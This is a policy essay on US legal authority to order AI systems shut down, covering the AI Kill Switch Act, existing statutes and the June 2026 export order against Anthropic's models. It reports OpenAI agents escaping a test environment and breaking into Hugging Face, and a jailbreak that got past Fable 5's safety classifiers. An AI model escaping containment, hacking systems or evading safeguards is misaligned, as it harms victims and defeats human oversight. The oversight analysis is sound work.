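# Federal power to order the shutdown of AI systems: the Department of Homeland Security proposal and the case for and against it

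## The terms, the agencies and the bill before Congress

An emergency-stop power is legal authority for a government body to compel a company to restrict or switch off an AI system. US law does not settle who may order a stop when an AI system is doing serious harm and its developer will not or cannot act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two models made by the AI company Anthropic, which then took both offline for every customer worldwide. In July two members of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) an emergency-stop power.

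### How a frontier model reaches its users

The orders a government can usefully give depend on how companies run these systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, costly to train and usually run for users by its developer. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to produce answers or actions is called inference. The developer copies the weights onto many servers in data centres, and each user request goes to one of these servers, which performs inference and sends back the result. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser. Software around the model carries out each action, feeds the outcome back and starts another round of inference. An agent that works for six hours therefore depends on a long series of separate requests,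 and whoever controls the servers can refuse the next one.

Members of the public send requests to the model through the developer's app or website, and businesses connect their software to it through a programming interface. Cloud companies also resell access to customers who may have no direct dealings with the developer, in some cases running copies of the weights in their own data centres.

A "shutdown" can mean that a company blocks one account, disables one capability, slows inference, refuses all outside users, or halts inference on every server. A company that refuses outside users may still run the model for its own staff. None of these acts destroys the weights, so the company can bring the model back later. There is no red button, as Scribner (2026) notes in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, because strong systems run across many machines at once.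 DW likewise describes a shutdown as disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run the weights, so the developer can stop only the copies on its own servers.

### Three things called a kill switch

In public debate, "kill switch" refers to three different things. The first is a company's shutdown capability, the technical means it keeps to restrict or stop its own system. The second is the government's emergency-stop power. The third is a shutdown order, which is a single use of that power against a named company and system and may require much less than a full shutdown.

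Each can exist without the others. OpenAI, for example, has a shutdown capability that doesn't involve the government. It rebuilt its internal response procedure after its agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Scribner, monitoring software now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, and the staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Salesforce sells a shutdown capability to its customers, who can halt a single request, one agent or an entire company account. The June order against Anthropic was nearly the reverse case, since the government used a trade power against a company that had no statutory duty to keep an off switch.

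A sensible law would probably both require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and give the government the power to order a shutdown. A company cannot obey such an order if its engineers never built a way to shut the system down. But requiring only the capability leaves the decision with the company, which loses revenue by stopping, and the legislator asked about a company that will not act.

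Several arguments bear on only one of the three. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a shutdown mechanism in advanced models. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports him as saying that the bill would leave use of the mechanism to the companies, not the federal government. The bill is a capability bill and creates no emergency-stop power. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. His objection is to the breadth of the duty on companies, and a drafter can meet much of it with thresholds of size and cost.

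Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has a different objection. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet take over computers on their own and resist a shutdown (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He would prefer mandatory monitoring. If he is right, companies can stop their systems today, but that does not establish who may compel them to do so.

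*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. In the same release, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI claims overwhelming public support for giving the government the power to shut systems down. The 86 percent figure does not establish that, because it concerns a duty on companies, and a voter could want every frontier model to have an off switch without wanting a cabinet secretary to have the power to use it.

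### The agencies

DHS is a cabinet department that Congress created through the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Its duties include border control, disaster relief and cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids, would carry out the bill.

Two other bodies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are part of the Commerce Department. BIS administers export controls. It can use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that it needs an export licence from that moment, without any public rulemaking. CAISI tests frontier models. The bill would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, while the government's specialist model testers work in the Commerce Department. Much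 of the later argument about the choice of agency stems from this separation.

### The bill in outline

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to a "covered entity", meaning a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Within 90 days of enactment, DHS, acting through CISA, must issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the means to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies must also report a "covered incident", the bill's term for an event that allows a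 shutdown order, within 15 days of learning of it. One such event is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. After determining that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has a veto. The company may seek reconsideration and court review, and it faces daily fines if it disobeys.

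The bill's dollar thresholds are only starting values. The same 90-day deadline applies to a rule updating the definitions of the companies and systems covered, and CISA must revisit those definitions every year, so Congress would be delegating much of the decision about who is subject to the law. The sponsors' summary lists throttling, or slowing a system down, among the abilities that companies must maintain. Under the bill's text, however, DHS must only consider throttling when it writes the rules, and the mandatory list contains only stronger steps. DHS could well add throttling by rule, and a proportionate order could presumably call for it, but the statute itself would not guarantee that every company had built it.

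In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) bases his case for the bill mainly on the Hugging Face breach, in which a test environment failed to contain a model. He cites the June episode against the view that the government already has the tools it needs. The government had to improvise, he writes, with a trade instrument that had no defined risk thresholds or graduated options. Under the new power, as he describes it, DHS would restrict a system first and shut it down only if lesser restrictions would not be enough. He also compares the power to recalls of food, toys and cars. The supporters his office lists are AI policy and safety advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and The Alliance for Secure AI.

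Open-weight models are the largest gap in the bill that Lieu concedes. He told CNBC, in an interview reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that the bill as written would not affect them, because people can take the models and change whatever they like. He left open whether Congress might later bring them into an alert system.

### Status and rivals

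Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress, and said on 9 November that this "can be done". On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. The post will give him a say over the agenda of the Democratic House that convenes on 3 January 2027, but the outgoing Republican majority controls the floor schedule in December. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

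It also competes for attention with broader measures. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and as introduced it would bar states from adding their own substantive obligations in those areas. Lieu opposes federal standards that act as a ceiling on state law. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep the more protective state laws, which brings the two sides closer, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu plans a further bill on safety testing and disclosure before the end of the year. H.R. 9917 already follows the approach Lieu supported in remarks on 1 December, when he said that Congress should set broad standards and let agencies carry them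 out because detailed requirements in a statute could need revisiting as the technology changes.

As of early December, no senator appears to have introduced a companion bill to H.R. 9917. Kennedy tried to advance his own bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats, and Paul objected. The Senate took no vote on the bill's merits, despite headlines that it had blocked the bill. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

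A more consequential Senate bill may come from John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government would have. This power would apply before customers have the model, while H.R. 9917 covers models already in service, so Congress could enact either or both.

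Few senators expected quick action on any of this. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as quoted in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The president and the new Congress

President Trump's remarks on the subject have been mixed. In an interview about AI risks to banking, broadcast on 15 April, Fox Business Network asked him whether government should have safeguards on AI such as a kill switch. He answered, "There should be" (Reuters, *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks*, 2026). On 29 July, after the OpenAI incident, he said "We're looking at controls" but warned against restrictions that would put the United States second to China (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*, 2026). In remarks that Scribner reported on 10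 September, he said that we "always have something to stop them" and spoke of "a little gear" for use on a robot one does not like.

Within days, Trump's tone had hardened. He called AI risks a hoax, described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

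These statements are perhaps less contradictory than they look. A president can want the power to shut down AI systems and still dislike rules about when he may use it. H.R. 9917 would give him that power through the Secretary of Homeland Security, who answers to him, but it would require a finding that an incident has occurred, a report to Congress and review by a court. His remarks don't settle whether he would sign it. His administration already took the step that the bill would regulate when Commerce acted against Anthropic's models in June.

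Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and plan a large number of AI bills for January 2027, a sharp shift from a Republican-led Congress that declined to restrict the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Committee hearings and floor votes on a kill switch bill are therefore much more likely, but enactment remains uncertain. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration, and before the election Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Moran's co-sponsorship may matter more in 2027 than the new Democratic majority, though an override would need far more Republican support than one co-sponsor.

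### The steps a drafter must take

Whether Congress takes up H.R. 9917 or starts afresh, a drafter has to work through roughly the following steps.

1. Establish what shutdown powers the government already has, since a new statute could duplicate them or leave agencies with competing claims.
2. Study the June 2026 order, in which an existing power met a working AI service.
3. Compare emergency-stop powers in other fields and countries, and see which of their safeguards would carry over.
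4. Choose the agency that gives the order.
5. Define the events that allow an order.
6. Specify how a company carries the order out, including what happens to customers who depend on the system.
7. Provide for hearings, court review and penalties on a timetable that suits an emergency.
8. Test the draft against the constitutional protections for speech and property and the limits on delegated power.
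9. Weigh whether central shutdown orders would make people safer. This comes late because the answer depends on the design: a narrow power with quick review carries different risks from a broad one without it.

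## Checking what shutdown powers the government already has

If the July breach of Hugging Face had gone on for days, with the agents running on American servers and OpenAI refusing to stop them, it is not obvious which official could have forced the company to act. Several statutes might supply the power, but Congress wrote most of them for foreign trade, war production or radio. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal survey, covers many of them. Its short answer was that the executive branch could not track and license frontier models without new legislation. Stopping one system in an emergency requires less legal authority than licensing all of them, so the government may still have the power to order a shutdown. The table applies the main candidates to this scenario.

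| Authority | Who holds it | What sets it off | What it reaches | Would it stop a US system for US users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | BIS | A sensitive item, use or recipient | Exports, and release of technology to foreign nationals | Only as a side effect |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Dealings with a foreign interest, except informational materials | No |
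| Foreign-adversary technology rules | Commerce Department | A foreign adversary's link to the technology | Technology and services coming into the US | Only if the supplier is foreign |
| Defense Production Act | President and delegated agencies | A national defence need | Contracts, scarce supplies, company information | Doubtful |
| Communications Act, section 706 | President | A proclaimed emergency (radio) or war or threat of war (wire) | Stations, devices and wire facilities | Doubtful, and for wire only in war or under threat of it |
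| CISA emergency directives | DHS | A threat to federal networks | Civilian federal agencies | Only for those agencies |
| Federal Trade Commission suit | The commission, through a court | An unfair or deceptive practice | The company sued | Possibly, but slowly |
| Justice Department suit or prosecution | Attorney General, through a court | A federal offence | The people or company responsible | Possibly, if someone is breaking the law |

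### Powers over foreign trade

Export controls give the government a way to act quickly in an emergency. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once. On 26 August 2022, for example, one restricted the chip maker Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The government does not publish these letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and they often precede a broader public rule.

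The weakness of this power is that export law governs only where a technology goes and who receives it. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), but an American customer using an American model on an American server exports nothing. A letter can cut off that customer only if the company cannot reliably separate its foreign users from the rest. A company that did check nationality could fully comply with the letter while its AI agents continued attacking computers in the United States.

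It is unclear whether export controls cover even users abroad. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software as an online service, and that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend them to remote use of controlled technology. The regulations also generally exclude software that its maker has published without restriction, so they give the government little power over open-weight models.

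The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the usual basis for economic sanctions. It lets the President regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Presidents invoke it readily. By the Institute for Law & AI's count, it was the sole or main statute in 65 of 71 emergencies declared since 1976. In some respects it goes further than export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services.

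But Congress exempted personal communications and "informational materials" from IEEPA, the second through the Berman Amendment, so that sanctions would not cut off the exchange of ideas. It is unsettled whether a model's weights or answers count as informational materials. If they do, the President cannot use the act to block them, even when the customer is foreign. The exemption hardly matters in the case of the runaway agents, because the threat begins at an American company and IEEPA does not cover it. The act would be more useful if a foreign intelligence service were directing the agents.

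The Commerce Department's rules on information technology from foreign adversaries rest on Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over hostile countries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American systems. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes that order as aimed at imports and at persons or countries that officials identify as adversaries. A chatbot that a Chinese company offers to Americans is therefore a more natural target than OpenAI's agents, which would not be covered even if they did great damage.

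### Powers over industry and communications

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic industry, which removes the foreign-trade problem. Title I lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and require companies to accept certain government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII includes a power to collect information. *The White House Chapter* (Center for American Progress, 2024) lists the act and IEEPA among the powers the White House could use to address AI.

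The Institute for Law & AI suggests that officials could in theory use Title I to order a company whose models fall short of safety requirements to put other work ahead of developing them. It calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and thinks it unlikely. The government has not used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the pandemic officials used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes President Trump's use of the act in October 2026, which was likewise meant to raise the output of oil refineries.

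Another suggestion is that the government could claim priority on cloud computing in a crisis. In principle, a large enough claim might push a dangerous model off its servers. But the government would have to want the computing for its own use, and the cloud company could presumably make room by dropping another customer instead.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, conclude that none of the act's powers fits neatly even with compelling a company to show its model to the government. A compelled shutdown fits even less well with a law about supply. Critics also objected that President Biden had used an act about production to restrict AI companies, but the Institute for Law & AI's survey called that objection legally dubious. Biden's measure, however, only required companies to report on their models and the results of safety tests, and Trump has since rescinded it. The wording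 of Title I gives more support to Ball and Frazier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that the material in question is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, which would be an odd finding to make about a model in order to switch it off.

The act is also temporary. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress later revived them until 30 September 2026, and the stopgap funding bill for this autumn included a further extension. A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. If the government relied on the act for AI emergencies, the act might have expired by the time one came.

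The wording of section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a kill switch. The section is codified as section 606 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, under the heading "War powers of President", and contains two closure powers with different triggers.

The first covers radio. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, the President may close any radio station. He may also close any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Because computers emit such radiation, the Institute for Law & AI thinks "device" could arguably include most of the servers and data centres that run AI. The navigation clause makes that reading hard to sustain. Congress revised the provision in 1951 to deal with radio signals that an enemy might use to find its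 way, and AI chips aren't used for navigation.

The second power covers facilities for wire communication, and Congress added it in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. A data centre sends its output over cables, so a government lawyer could at least argue that it is such a facility. But the power requires a proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States, so a software failure at a company wouldn't qualify. It ends no later than six months after that state or threat does.

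In either form the power would be crude because it closes a whole facility, so hospital records stored in the same building as an AI model might go offline with it. A company that disobeys can be fined at most $5,000, although an individual who wilfully disobeys can face a year in prison. The section entitles the owner to compensation if the government uses or controls the facility, but not if the government closes it.

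Some commentators nonetheless read section 706 as allowing the president to shut down the internet. Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies?* reports that Rand Paul, the senator who blocked Kennedy's kill switch bill this September, earlier joined a bipartisan group seeking to amend section 706. A drafter who wants a narrow power over AI systems has reason to state explicitly that it does not expand the president's powers under that section.

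### What DHS and the courts can do now

DHS can already issue compulsory cybersecurity orders through CISA, but they bind only civilian federal agencies. In December 2020, CISA issued an emergency directive ordering agencies to disconnect SolarWinds network software that hackers had compromised. A similar directive could make agencies stop using an AI company's product or block the company's AI agents from their networks. The company could still run the system for everyone else, and the directive would not protect private victims.

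Congress has also given DHS a fund for helping those victims. According to Ball and Frazier, CISA can use it to pay for threat hunting, malware analysis and network protection for public and private bodies if the head of CISA finds that a significant cyber incident is likely to occur imminently. They think the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably meet that standard. The fund would let DHS help Hugging Face repair its systems for as long as the attack lasted, but would not let it order OpenAI to end the attack.

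Courts can order a private company to stop, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most promising route to such an order. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. The commission doesn't need a foreign buyer, a war or a completed harm, and it can ask a federal judge for an injunction while its case proceeds. It has also reached settlements that required companies to delete models built from illegally collected data, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, and deletion is a harsher remedy than any shutdown under H.R. 9917.

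However, those settlements came from data security cases, and commentators the institute cites consider section 5 an "awkward tool" for national security dangers. The commission would have to persuade a judge at short notice that an attack on computer systems is an injury to consumers. Section 5 is probably the existing power that best fits the runaway agents, but the government couldn't count on it in an emergency.

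The Justice Department would have to identify an offence to force a shutdown. Federal law lets it seek an injunction against a continuing fraud, for example, but there appears to be no general provision for enjoining an AI system just because it is dangerous. The hacking and fraud statutes require knowledge or intent, and at the start of a loss of control nobody may have either. Once the company knows what its agents are doing and lets them continue, the department has a stronger case and could threaten charges. Most executives would presumably then stop the system, though one who sincerely believed that the government had its facts wrong might not.

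### Executive Order 14409 and the power to ask

Officials can also ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for such requests within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

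Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The White House reads this as a bar on licensing. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the export order against Anthropic, ten days later, imposed the preclearance that the President had disclaimed. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the clause is narrower than either side suggests, because it only stops agencies from treating this section as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves the authority that other laws give them, including export controls, and a third denies anyone an enforceable right under the order. The President can also revoke the whole document, as he did Biden's order on AI.

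The framework would have done nothing about the Hugging Face agents, because it deals with access before release and has no procedure for a system that is already causing harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, or that the review may be too short to find the risks. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, worries instead that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

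### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported on 25 June that the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office had asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said the request was due to the model's hacking abilities, which were similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos.

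OpenAI complied the next day. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributed the limited preview to the government's request and objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". About 20 partners had access at first, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases “our strongest model yet”*. The selection was informal. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it shared names and received the government's feedback.

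CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and general release followed on 9 July. But a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies.

The denial is legally correct, since no statute required OpenAI to wait, but it does not describe the events very well. The same outlet had reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI also had a recent example of what could follow a refusal. According to former White House AI adviser David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein relays, officials had asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in a model's safeguards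 or withdraw the model, and the export order came after Anthropic refused.

Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order, so a threat alone probably doesn't explain the company's cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks after the preview, which is roughly what happened. The government got its tests, the company lost 13 days of general sales, and nobody went to court. This is a respectable result for a model that has not yet reached the public, and a statute need not end similar arrangements.

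### What a company can do about a request

A company that thinks a request is unjustified has few legal options. Federal courts can review an agency's final action, which generally means a decision that determines someone's rights or obligations, and a request determines neither. The White House's denial makes a challenge even harder, because if officials neither require nor grant permission, there is no refusal to appeal. OpenAI also could not have sued to enforce the promise that participation was voluntary, because the clause denied enforceable rights.

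Government coercion can be unlawful, however. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors notices about objectionable titles. The notices were formally only advice, but the distributors had good reason to fear prosecution if they ignored them. The court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), holding that officials may not use threats against private parties to suppress speech. An AI company would have to prove that officials had threatened it and that releasing a model is protected speech. OpenAI would have struggled to prove a threat because it had publicly called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability". An ordinary lawsuit would also have barely begun by 9 July.

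The company's remaining option is to refuse. If the government gives way, the company wins. If the government issues a formal order, the company can finally challenge it in court, but its product may be offline while the judge considers the case. This rewards companies for complying quietly, which leaves the public with no record of the officials' reasons. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime". A hospital or small software firm outside the approved group is in a worse position than the developer because it has no part in the negotiations.

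### The gap a statute would fill

Existing law gives the federal government no quick way to order an American company to restrict a running AI system when the danger comes from the system's own behaviour and the victims are in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls the substitutes for such a power "ad hoc legal contortions". Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must supply standards and a process if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off.

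The best argument against a new statute is that the government has already got what it wanted twice without one, once by sending Anthropic a letter and once by asking OpenAI to wait. The letter worked because Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, and the request worked because OpenAI was willing to comply. Neither method would work on a developer that could verify its users and refused to cooperate, which is the kind of developer an emergency-stop power is meant for.

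This is a reason to write a narrower law than some supporters of a kill switch may want. Congress needn't duplicate export controls for foreign access, sanctions for foreign attackers or CISA's directives for federal networks, and it can leave testing before release to a separate bill. But it must decide how the new power relates to the existing ones. If officials can choose between a statutory order with hearings and a private letter without them, some will choose the letter. The law could make the new procedure the only route for domestic emergencies, and require officials to put any request to withhold or withdraw a model in writing, with reasons, and report it to Congress.

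## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the end of that evening, nobody could use them, including Americans. No statute specified what officials had to prove, whom they had to hear or when they had to lift the restriction, so they relied on a trade regulation about foreign military intelligence and settled the rest in phone calls and meetings. Most of what is known about those talks comes from unnamed officials and Anthropic, whose accounts differ on important points.

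### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and one of its main protections was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such protections, and a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given any subscriber something close to Mythos 5.

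The government and Anthropic had already clashed over access to Mythos. A couple of weeks before the order, officials threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with access had, according to the White House, direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off the organisation, a global telecom firm, without needing the threat (*They screwed us*, 2026).

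On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon gave administration officials a report by its researchers describing a jailbreak. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and at least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

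Anthropic did not comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction, then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times.

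The export regulations exclude US citizens and lawful permanent residents from the term "foreign person" but include people in the country on work visas, among them some of Anthropic's staff. Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

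Commerce apparently intended the effect on Americans. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick back that night, after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, Commerce used a restriction on foreigners to achieve a general shutdown that export law gave it no direct power to order.

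### Two accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's version on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the barrier between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Amodei had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks called the order reluctant and wanted it lifted once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks presented all this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his post is good evidence of the administration's position but weaker evidence of what Amodei said on the phone.

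Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a more formal account to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. It said on 12 June that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read particular code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, although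 a source close to the company had earlier said only that officials were notified and did not object.

By 30 June Anthropic had tested its claim about other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Axios notes in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that security teams often use such code to understand and repair flaws. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read it and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents.

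The two sides may have disagreed less about the report than about what to infer from it. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, any way around Fable's safeguards is alarming because of the abilities they restrict, even if the first person to find it obtained nothing special. Anthropic answered that its classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique had unblocked only requests within that margin. If so, the technique did not show that the dangerous abilities were within reach.

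The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of this argument, since the company named the models it tested and the government has published no test results. Still, officials who received the report on Thursday night could not know whether a variant of the technique would go further. That uncertainty might justify a pause of a few days to find out, but it is a poor reason for an order with no end date.

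It is unclear how much testing the government did before it acted. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention, but the account does not establish whether it did so before sending the letter. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers, as well as Amazon, had raised concerns. When committee members pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department. Less than a day passed between Amazon's report and the 1 pm demand, which is enough time to repeat Amazon's prompts but not to study the models' safeguards. Anthropic says that government, outside and internal testers had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before launch.

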